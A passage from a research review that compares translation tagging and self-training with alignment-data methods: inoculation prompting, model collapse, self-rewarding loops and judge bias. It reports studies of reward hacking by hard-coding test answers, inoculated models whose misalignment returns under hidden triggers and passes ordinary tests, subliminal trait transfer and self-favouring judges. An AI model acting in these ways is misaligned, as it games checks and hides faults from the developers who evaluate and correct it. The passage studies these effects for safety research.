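Caswell and colleagues found no substantial difference between tagged and untagged forward translation, and the tagged version often scored about 0.2 points lower. One might have expected tags to help most here, because the system learns to write the machine-written half of the data. For English to German, both versions did worse than real pairs alone. Tagging also didn't help when the researchers combined forward translation with back-translation.

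A smaller test gave a similar result. In *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training*, Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Isa (2020) added forward translations of 400,000 English sentences to about 153,000 real English–German pairs. The system scored 20.98 without tags and 21.02 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

One plausible reason is that the generator learned from the same real pairs as the final system. Its translations are close to what the final system would produce, so $p_{\text{syn}}$ and $p_{\text{real}}$ are nearly the same and a tag marks little difference. The two differ much more in back-translation, because the synthetic pairs have unnatural sources and natural targets.

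This can't be the whole explanation. Forward translation made the English-to-German system worse, so its targets must have contained something harmful, and the tag failed to keep it out. In forward translation, the source sentences are natural in both tagged and untagged pairs, which may make it easier for habits to spread from one kind of pair to the other. BLEU could also have missed an improvement in fluency, as it often does. These experiments offer no support for simply marking machine-written responses in alignment data.

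### Tags for instruction backtranslation

The most direct test in alignment data comes from instruction backtranslation. Li and colleagues cited tagged back-translation as their model and labelled both of their data sources. The 3,200 human-written examples came with the system prompt "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." The web passages with generated instructions came with "Answer with knowledge from web search." (A system prompt is a general instruction placed before a conversation.)

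| System prompts in training | System prompt in use | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59.96% | 3.09 |
| One for each source | None | 62.70% | 3.07 |
| One for each source | The assistant prompt | 62.69% | 3.06 |
| One for each source | Both prompts together | 66.47% | 3.04 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the labels helped, but the evidence is weak. The best labelled result is 6.5 points above the unlabelled one. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of this difference is

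$$\sqrt{3.04^2+3.09^2}\approx 4.3,$$

so the gain is only 1.5 standard errors. A difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, would occur about 13% of the time by chance. Both models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might show a clearer difference, but separate standard errors aren't enough to calculate it.

Another reason for doubt is that Li and colleagues picked the best of three system prompts for the labelled model but tried only one setting with the unlabelled model. If the three settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about 2.6 points too high on average. The errors are probably correlated, which would make this advantage smaller. The standard errors are also about the size we would expect from testing on 250 prompts, so they don't cover the variation between training runs.

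The result doesn't resemble the one from translation either. The translation system did best without the synthetic tag and lost about 3 points with it. The comparable gain for Li and colleagues, with no system prompt, is 2.7 points, or 0.6 standard errors. Testing a difference that small reliably would take about 2,500 prompts, ten times as many as they used. Their model did best with both labels together, though it never saw that combination in training. The labels are ordinary instructions, so perhaps the model followed both and gave helpful answers with more information.

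The labels may be more useful for controlling the model. Li and colleagues also found that the assistant prompt tended to produce safer responses to their 30 sensitive requests.

### Labels for quality and source

Labelling by source is a form of conditional training, in which a model learns to respond differently depending on a label, and the developer chooses the label when using the model. *OpenChat* (2023) applies this to conversations of mixed quality. Each data source $c$ has its own conversation template, the fixed text that surrounds each message. In simplified form, training then maximises

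$$\sum_c w_c\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c),$$

where $D_c$ is the data from source $c$ and the weight $w_c$ is larger for the better source. In use, the model always receives the template that marked GPT-4's conversations during training, which prompts it to answer in the style of the better data.

In machine translation, a tag marks data that the system should not imitate by default. *OpenChat* instead uses a label to request the data the model should imitate, which requires sources of different quality but no human responses. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends this idea by labelling each example with the kind of evaluation it received, so that a developer can later request the behaviour that a stricter evaluation would reward. Only two small experiments support it so far.

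Labels can also help in pre-training, when a model first learns from web text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, then left the addresses out at the end of training so that the model would work without them. The model needed up to 33% less training to reach the same performance. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the model's answers or make harmful output less likely. The study did not examine how these labels interact with post-training.

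Later work suggests that a simple label for synthetic text would be too vague to speed up pre-training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that labels placed before a document helped only when they were detailed, though a broad quality score did help when placed after the text. Labels can also make models worse at inferring structure from a short context, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found using artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled. A model that always receives a label can rely on it instead of learning to work without it.

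### Inoculation prompting

The strongest evidence for labels on responses comes from inoculation prompting. When training responses contain an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for that trait, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. The aim is for the model to learn to show the trait only when the instruction is present.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by training GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

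Another of their experiments is closer to tagged back-translation. Half the responses were in Spanish and half in French, and ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Labeling some of the outputs therefore determined what the model wrote by default, which tagging forward translations did not do.

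The method also reduces more serious problems. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect in three datasets by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that the method reduced the share of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

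Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers score its work. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four training instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every example was a hack. It had apparently learned Python and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two other Qwen models hacked almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

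### Why labels can work on responses

Tan and colleagues propose that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. A short calculation shows how this could work. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, and $z_t$ the raw score from which it calculates that probability. The training loss for the token changes with the score at the rate

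$$\frac{\partial(-\log\pi_t)}{\partial z_t}=-(1-\pi_t).$$

Suppose a training response is written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction, the model might give the first Spanish word a probability of 1%, and training pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might be 95%, and training pushes the score up with a strength of only 0.05. The capital letters are still unlikely under that instruction, so the model learns to use them.

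A new tag in translation can't work this way because it starts with no meaning, and the system has to learn from millions of examples what it goes with. For a language model, a description of the trait has meaning before this training starts. In the experiment on insecure code, Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless token had no protective effect, and neither did a similar prompt that mentioned code but not the errors. But a new label can work if the model is taught its meaning first. After the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction. The effect was weaker in the equivalent test, which used capital letters and a character called Alice.

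Wichers and colleagues similarly found that instructions generally gave better protection if they produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The exception was the Qwen model trained to program on examples of hacks. None of the instructions made it hack before training, yet they still protected it, so something other than lack of surprise must contribute to the protection.

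*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, by Riché and Warncke, describes a confound across seven experimental setups. A model can come to associate everything it learns with a prompt that was always present in training. Removing the prompt then weakens wanted habits as well as unwanted ones, regardless of the prompt's meaning. A tag has a similar effect in translation. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation's benefit this effect explains, and the amount seems to vary a lot between setups. It probably doesn't explain all of the benefit, since unrelated instructions worked much worse in the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, and *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that relevant prompts protected more than placebos.

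Labels might succeed on responses here, despite failing in forward translation, for two reasons. The labelled trait was very different from the behaviour the researchers wanted, which gave the label something to separate, and the models already understood the label. Both conditions require a developer to know what is wrong with the data. "This response contains invented facts" could be a useful label for the right examples, but "a model wrote this response" doesn't identify any particular fault.

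### How a labelled trait comes back

A label makes a trait conditional without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that short prompts about the security of the model's code, which had not appeared in training, could bring back broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that with the right trigger, inoculated models were as broadly misaligned as models trained without protection. Such a model can look safe in ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger.

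The triggers are hard to predict. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the unwanted trait returned under prompts that resembled the training instruction, shared its keywords or mentioned the same subject. It even returned under prompts that negated the instruction, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." A developer who adds such a line for safety could therefore cause the behaviour they meant to prevent.

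An invented label doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a special quarantine token that wouldn't occur in normal use. After further training on risky advice, related cues without the token still increased misalignment. Tags are useful in translation because they separate the data incompletely, so useful knowledge passes from tagged to untagged sentences. In alignment data, the same incomplete separation lets harmful behaviour pass through as well.

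Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced the leakage by labelling only part of the data. Most of their training examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as technical vocabulary in harmful financial advice, and only 5% were clean. Ordinary inoculation adds the instruction to every example, so the model never sees how to behave without it. They instead gave the clean examples varied ordinary prompts and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of training. Across six setups, the resulting models showed less of the unwanted trait under other prompts and more of the wanted one than models trained with ordinary inoculation. Some leakage remained, more than in models trained entirely on clean data.

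Tagged back-translation uses the same arrangement, with tags on synthetic pairs but not on real ones. Caswell and colleagues found that noise stopped helping when they added it to all the sources, and labelling every response has a similar drawback. Some labelling mistakes also do more harm than others. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that leakage rose substantially when they treated bad examples as clean, but changed little when they labelled clean examples as bad. A developer who isn't sure about an example should therefore label it.

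The same study tried to limit deliberate use of the trait by linking it to a password. The trait appeared much less often with a wrong password or none, so a developer could remove the real password from users' messages. This would make the known trigger harder to use, but unknown triggers might still work.

Inoculation also can't supply a good behaviour that the data lacks. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims. Inoculation rarely made them correct the claim and give the right answer. The same limit would apply to invented facts, since a model can learn not to repeat a falsehood without learning the truth.

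Despite these problems, the method has moved beyond small experiments. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has reported using it on two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

Tagging carries over in part to alignment data. Labels can change a model's default behavior even when they mark the responses it is trained on, an effect they did not have in forward translation. But most of the evidence concerns traits that researchers had planted or selected and could describe. Li and colleagues ran the closest test of a plain tag for synthetic data, and it was too small to show a benefit. A plain tag would also need untagged responses for contrast, and in datasets like the one for Olmo 3, models wrote all the responses. A small set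 of carefully checked responses could provide that contrast, as the 5% of clean examples did for Dymkiewicz and colleagues, but no experiment covered here tested this on the ordinary faults of machine-written text.

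## Repeated rounds of self-training

A developer can use each improved model to write the training data for the next one. Better data might then correct earlier flaws, or the flaws might build up from round to round. Translation researchers tried this first, using training data in which people had written all the outputs.

### Iterative back-translation

Ordinary back-translation trains the backward model on real pairs and then leaves it alone. Iterative back-translation improves the backward model too. Hoang, Koehn and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, describe it as a loop between the two directions:

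1. Train a German-to-English model on the real pairs and have it translate a large amount of German text.
2. Train an English-to-German model on the real pairs and these back-translations, with the human German as the output.
3. Have that model translate English text into German, and train a new German-to-English model with the human English as the output.
4. Return to the German text with the new model and replace the old back-translations.

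In round $k$, an ideal student of the synthetic pairs learns

$$p_k(y\mid \hat{x})\;\propto\; p(y)\,q_k(\hat{x}\mid y).$$

The backward model $q_k$ changes from round to round, but the distribution of human text $p(y)$ stays the same. Patterns typical of machine text therefore can't build up in the outputs, and a better model can rewrite a bad input in the next round. Every round also includes the real pairs, which helps keep the meanings right.

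With 100,000 real pairs per language, the gains levelled off quickly. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Direction | Real pairs only | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 16.7 | 22.1 | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| English to French | 18.0 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Farsi to English | 21.7 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| English to Farsi | 16.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 17.2 |

For French, changing the system that generated the back-translations helped more than adding rounds. One round with back-translations from an older statistical system scored 23.7 into English and 23.5 into French, better than three rounds with a neural system.

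With much more real data, a second round between English and German added 0.5 to 1.1 points. Repetition may not explain the whole gain, because Hoang and colleagues also used a deeper network to generate the second set of back-translations. They also tried dual learning extensively and saw no improvement from it.

Human-written outputs aren't enough to protect the loop if it has no real translation pairs. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2020), in *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?*, ran 60 short rounds between English and German with no parallel data in training. They varied only the system that wrote the first translations. A rule-based system that scored 19.1 from German to English led to a final score of 27.3, but a strong neural system that scored 32.5 led to only 29.6. The final systems' translations were also more alike than those of the initial systems. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that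 the method has a hard ceiling. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020) found that the loop can't recover if the first model is too poor.

### Tags across rounds

If tags keep the flaws of synthetic data separate, they might also help a system benefit from repeated rounds of self-training. Caswell and colleagues tested this on English-to-Romanian translation. They used a tagged system to improve the Romanian-to-English generator, raising its test score from 31.9 to 37.3. They then trained new English-to-Romanian systems on the generator's output.

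| Back-translations | BLEU before (development / test) | BLEU after (development / test) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.6 / 32.6 | 31.3 / 32.8 | −0.1 |
| With noise | 29.9 / 32.0 | 31.2 / 32.6 | +1.0 |
| With a tag | 30.5 / 33.0 | 31.4 / 33.4 | +0.7 |

The plain system gained nothing from a much better generator. Caswell and colleagues suggest that the tagged and noised systems could learn from the better translations without picking up their remaining flaws. But the noised system started lowest and still finished slightly behind the plain one, so its larger gain mostly made up for its lower start. On the test set alone, the tagged system gained 0.4 points and the plain one gained 0.2.

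The same experiment from English to German showed no change with tags. The researchers warn against reading much into so few experiments with such small effects. Tags may make further rounds more useful, but this is weak evidence for it.

### Loops in which the model writes the outputs

Most alignment loops resemble repeated forward translation, which can work well for one round. Abdulmumin and colleagues retrained a weak English-to-German system on its own translations and more than doubled its score, but the same method gained only 1.5 points from English to Vietnamese. We can't tell from either result what a second or third round would do.

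Suppose that a model samples responses, a filter keeps each one with probability $r(x,y)$, and the next model fits the survivors perfectly. After $k$ rounds,

$$p_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)^k.$$

This formula has no fixed human distribution, so the filter's preferences compound, whether they are sound or not. If the filter keeps 80% of padded answers and 60% of equally good concise ones, a model that starts with equal numbers of each will write about 81% padded answers after five rounds. An answer the first model would never give still has a probability of zero.

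Without a filter, the formula leaves the model unchanged on average, but each round uses a finite sample, so chance alone can remove rare material.

### How rare items disappear

Take a dataset of 1,000 responses, in which 900 are of one common kind and the other 100 are each of a different rare kind. A model learns these frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 new responses, which replace the old ones. The chance that a particular rare kind is missing from the new set is

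$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{1000}\Big)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

If a kind of example is missing from one round's data, it can't return, because the next model has no example of it. A kind that survives may appear two or three times, which makes it less likely to disappear in the next round, though it could still disappear later.

| Rounds of replacement | Rare kinds expected to remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
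| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

The model in this example makes no errors. On average, rare kinds still make up 10% of the responses after ten rounds, so a developer who tracked only that share would see nothing wrong. No kind would vanish from the training data if the developer kept the original 1,000 responses in it.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of decline model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. By the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often has much less variety.

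The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had the model continue every passage of the original text, fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process. Performance on real text got worse when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when each round included a random 10% of it. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. The researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which favours likely text, so sampling accidents can't be the only cause of the narrowing.

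### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally delete old data whenever they train a new model. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. In one version, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, and in the other they joined it. Error on the original kind of story rose with replacement, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. (The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so no human text was involved.)

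They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where each round adds new random noise to the data. If the error after the first round is $E_1$, then after $n$ rounds

$$E_{\text{replace}}=nE_1,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1\approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

With replacement, each round passes on all its noise to the next. With accumulation, the data from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the total when it is added, so its noise adds $E_1/i^2$ to the squared error. After ten rounds, the squared error is $10E_1$ with replacement and $1.55E_1$ with accumulation. A larger dataset doesn't explain the whole difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let a purely synthetic dataset grow at the same rate, the error still increased without limit, though slowly.

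Rare items can still disappear even when average error stays limited. In the same study, face-generating models trained on accumulated data kept major differences such as gender but seemed to stop producing glasses and other accessories.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement since then has been about definitions. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. When an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, one group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare data to be lost, but no catastrophic decline in large models' average performance. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, two of the paper's four authors, also worked on the reply by Gerstgrasser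 and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent support for this view.

Other researchers are less reassured. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress as its dataset grows, though the model would not necessarily get worse each round. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and suggests that a loop may need fresh real data in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to averaging over many imagined training runs, since a developer usually has only one. In the example with 100 rare kinds, the average hides the losses in any particular run.

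Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, work out how much fresh real data is enough in a simple case. Each round adds a mixture of real and synthetic samples to a growing dataset, and the model, a bell-shaped distribution, can't tell them apart. If $\alpha_t$ is the synthetic share of round $t$'s new data, and $w_t$ is that data's share of the whole dataset, the model converges to the truth exactly when

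$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\,w_t=\infty.$$

Any fixed share of real data above zero satisfies this condition, but convergence can be very slow if more than half of each batch is synthetic. With batches of equal size and a synthetic share of 90%, the squared error of the estimated average eventually falls only as $t^{-0.2}$. Cutting this error tenfold then takes 100,000 times as many rounds, but only ten times as many when most of the data is real.

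By late 2026, there was strong evidence that models collapse when synthetic data replaces all other data, but only weak evidence of a general breakdown when developers keep real data. Losing rare material remains a reasonable worry. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that this loss may affect low-resource languages and marginalised communities first.

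Most of this work concerns general text or images, whereas much alignment data comes from a fixed teacher model and involves only one round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing, provided that the data comes from stable sources. A model trained on a fixed teacher's output may still copy the teacher's faults, but they won't grow with each round.

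### Self-rewarding models

Alignment loops also differ from these experiments because they select among the model's outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a single model write responses and judge them. They started with Llama 2 70B, 3,200 human-written examples, and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO, and the resulting model repeated the process.

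The win rates in the table are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate | Average answer length (first model = 1) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the initial examples | 9.94% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one round of its own data | 15.38% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds of its own data | 20.44% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

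The model got better at both writing answers and judging them, and the researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. But the answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to rate long answers higher. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9% over the two rounds, and on school mathematics from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off, but they ran too few rounds to observe this.

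Later experiments ran longer and did find a decline. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) compared its method with one in which the model judged its own answers. Both methods' win rates, corrected for length, fell in the third round. With a Llama 3 model, the self-judging method's win rate rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. The study reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the fall.

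*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to keep the judge improving by having the model also judge its own judgements. The judge's agreement with people rose from 57.7% after the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. The model's MT-Bench score peaked at 8.34 after the third round, then slipped to 8.29. In these experiments, the loops produced gains for about two or three rounds. Iterative back-translation levelled off about as soon, but its scores then moved by only 0.1 points up or down.

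### What outside checks change

A model that judges its own answers can raise its score by writing better answers or by judging more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that simple self-checking led the model to approve almost every response. Its score on IFEval, which a program grades, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

Updating the judge on its own labels doesn't solve this. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) refreshed an image generator's judge this way over five rounds. Each refresh helped briefly, but the judge's best correlation with outside judges fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

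Even occasional access to correct answers can help. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied training with a checker that makes systematic mistakes. In runs that would have levelled off early, using a perfect checker once every ten steps mostly repaired the damage. Runs that were heading for collapse needed it every second step. The amount of outside checking needed therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the usual checker makes.

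Self-training can't teach a model everything, even with a perfect checker. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) trained a model on its own verified solutions in a small programming language for transforming strings. The trained model did better than the original with few attempts per problem, but the original solved more problems when both had many attempts. The training made existing abilities more reliable without extending them, as the formula for filtered loops would predict. This result comes from one small artificial task, so it doesn't set a limit on what large-scale reinforcement learning can achieve.

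### Traits in unrelated data

Checks on content may also miss some of what passes from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Some models trained on numbers from a misaligned model became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

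The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof about models that start with the same parameters. If the teacher has taken one small training step, a small step training the student on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) later traced most of the transfer to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different choices. Rephrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the transfer.

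If a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, and trains both from the same base model, a hidden fault in the first version could reach the second through data that looks harmless.

Translation research offers no clear precedent for a general trait passing through unrelated text. The nearest case in the earlier literature is the image system that hid details of photographs in its maps, but the hidden code described the particular photograph, and two networks had learned it together. Dankers and Raunak found that student translation models hallucinate more when they learn from a teacher model's output, but bad translations in the data could explain that.

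The warning about repeated rounds applies in part to alignment data that models write themselves. In both fields the gains mostly end after two or three rounds, and a loop can make a strong model worse if it stops using outside evidence. Translation's main safeguard, human text kept on the output side in every round, is missing when models write their own responses. Keeping human examples in the data can protect rare material, and independent checks can stop a judge from drifting, but neither is a proven defence against traits that the text doesn't show.

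## Preference labels produced by a model

Even a judge that never changes can make a model worse if its errors all favor the same kind of text. Back-translation offers no direct guidance on this problem, because a translation pair provides a text to imitate, not a ranking of two texts. A model that learned perfectly from such pairs would write only what its training data contains. Preference labels mark the better of two texts, and training on many of them can produce text unlike any of those compared.

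### From a ranking to a reward

Most preference training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The losses for reward models and DPO are the negative logarithm of this probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred.

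Suppose a judge compares equally good answers of 300 and 400 words and picks the longer one 55% of the time. Someone reading a sample of the labels would hardly notice the bias, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels would give the extra 100 words a reward of $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx 0.20$.

Training then looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving too far from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best compromise is

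$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the extra 100 words multiply the odds of an answer by about 7.4. If the original model wrote both lengths equally often, the new one writes the longer answer 88% of the time, compared with 55% for a model that only imitated the judge's winners.

The effect also extends to answers longer than any the judge compared. If the original model wrote an 800-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward kept rising with length at the same rate, such answers would make up 84% of the new model's output. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and a real reward model may not continue the trend as steadily. But the self-rewarding model's answers also grew longer, more than doubling in length over two rounds.

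### Choosing translations with an automatic metric

The closest precedent in translation comes from systems that use an automatic metric to choose their output. BLEU's bias towards translated references distorts a test score, but here the metric also affects what the system writes. One common method is minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system samples a set $C$ of candidate translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to all of them:

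$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y'\in C}u(y,y').$$

The function $u$ is a translation metric that uses $y'$ in place of a human reference. A simpler method picks the candidate that a quality-estimation model scores highest.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each source text in 14 language pairs. They used each of many metrics to choose among the translations, then scored those choices with the other metrics. In the table, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural networks that predict translation quality, while chrF counts shared character sequences. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token and uses no metric.

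| Method of choosing | MetricX score (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL score | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

Scores on each metric were highest for the translations selected with that metric. Translations selected with either of the two neural metrics also scored well above greedy decoding on the other, so a researcher who used one to select and the other to evaluate would have concluded that the method worked.

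Human raters mostly disagreed. They marked errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and choosing translations with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In a few cases it was significantly worse, including when MetricX was used for Chinese to English. In one Chinese message, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out that afternoon. Choosing with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

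Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suspect those gains came mainly from fluency, and that newer systems are so fluent that the metrics' biases cancel the benefit. If they are right, a biased judge may do more harm as the models it selects from improve.

Averaging the ranks from several metrics produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding, probably because the metrics have different biases. CometKiwi, for example, gave the out-of-stock translation a lower score than the greedy one.

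### Filtering training data with a metric

Metrics can also influence a system through its training data, which is closer to what happens in alignment. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when a developer uses the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. They selected sets of 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, either at random or with one of three quality-estimation metrics, and trained a small Gemma model on each set. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

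| Method of selecting the training pairs | CometKiwi score | XCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) | chrF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| XCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

Filtering probably improved the system, because nearly all the scores are better than with random selection. But each neural metric ranks its own selection first, so a developer can't use these scores to determine which filter is best. Human ratings could have settled this, but the experiment didn't include any.

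Language models that act as judges cause the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a model built for judging, to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their score from COMET, another neural metric, fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

At the 2024 translation competition, a system that used COMET to choose its output ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. Researchers now often guard against this by evaluating with different metrics from the one used for selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), for instance, reserves one metric for selection, evaluates with five others, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese.

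Switching to another single metric may not be enough. Pombal and colleagues found that XCOMET and MetricX were no better than COMET at ranking the competition system against its rivals, even though COMET had chosen that system's output. They also tried to correct COMET's scores by predicting them from other metrics, but this barely improved agreement with human rankings (0.8278 with the correction and 0.8277 without, on a scale from 0 to 1). The correction helped slightly more among the strongest systems (0.685 with it and 0.678 without).

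### Self-preference

A language model can both write answers and judge them, so it can favour its own writing, unlike COMET, which doesn't write translations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries without being told who had written them. The models tended to favour their own. At least some of this must be bias, because when two models compare the same two summaries and each picks its own, they can't both be right. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing also made it favour that writing more.

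However, a good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with outside judgements of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses problems with known solutions. It gave Qwen2.5 72B pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one its own, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the model picked its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time.

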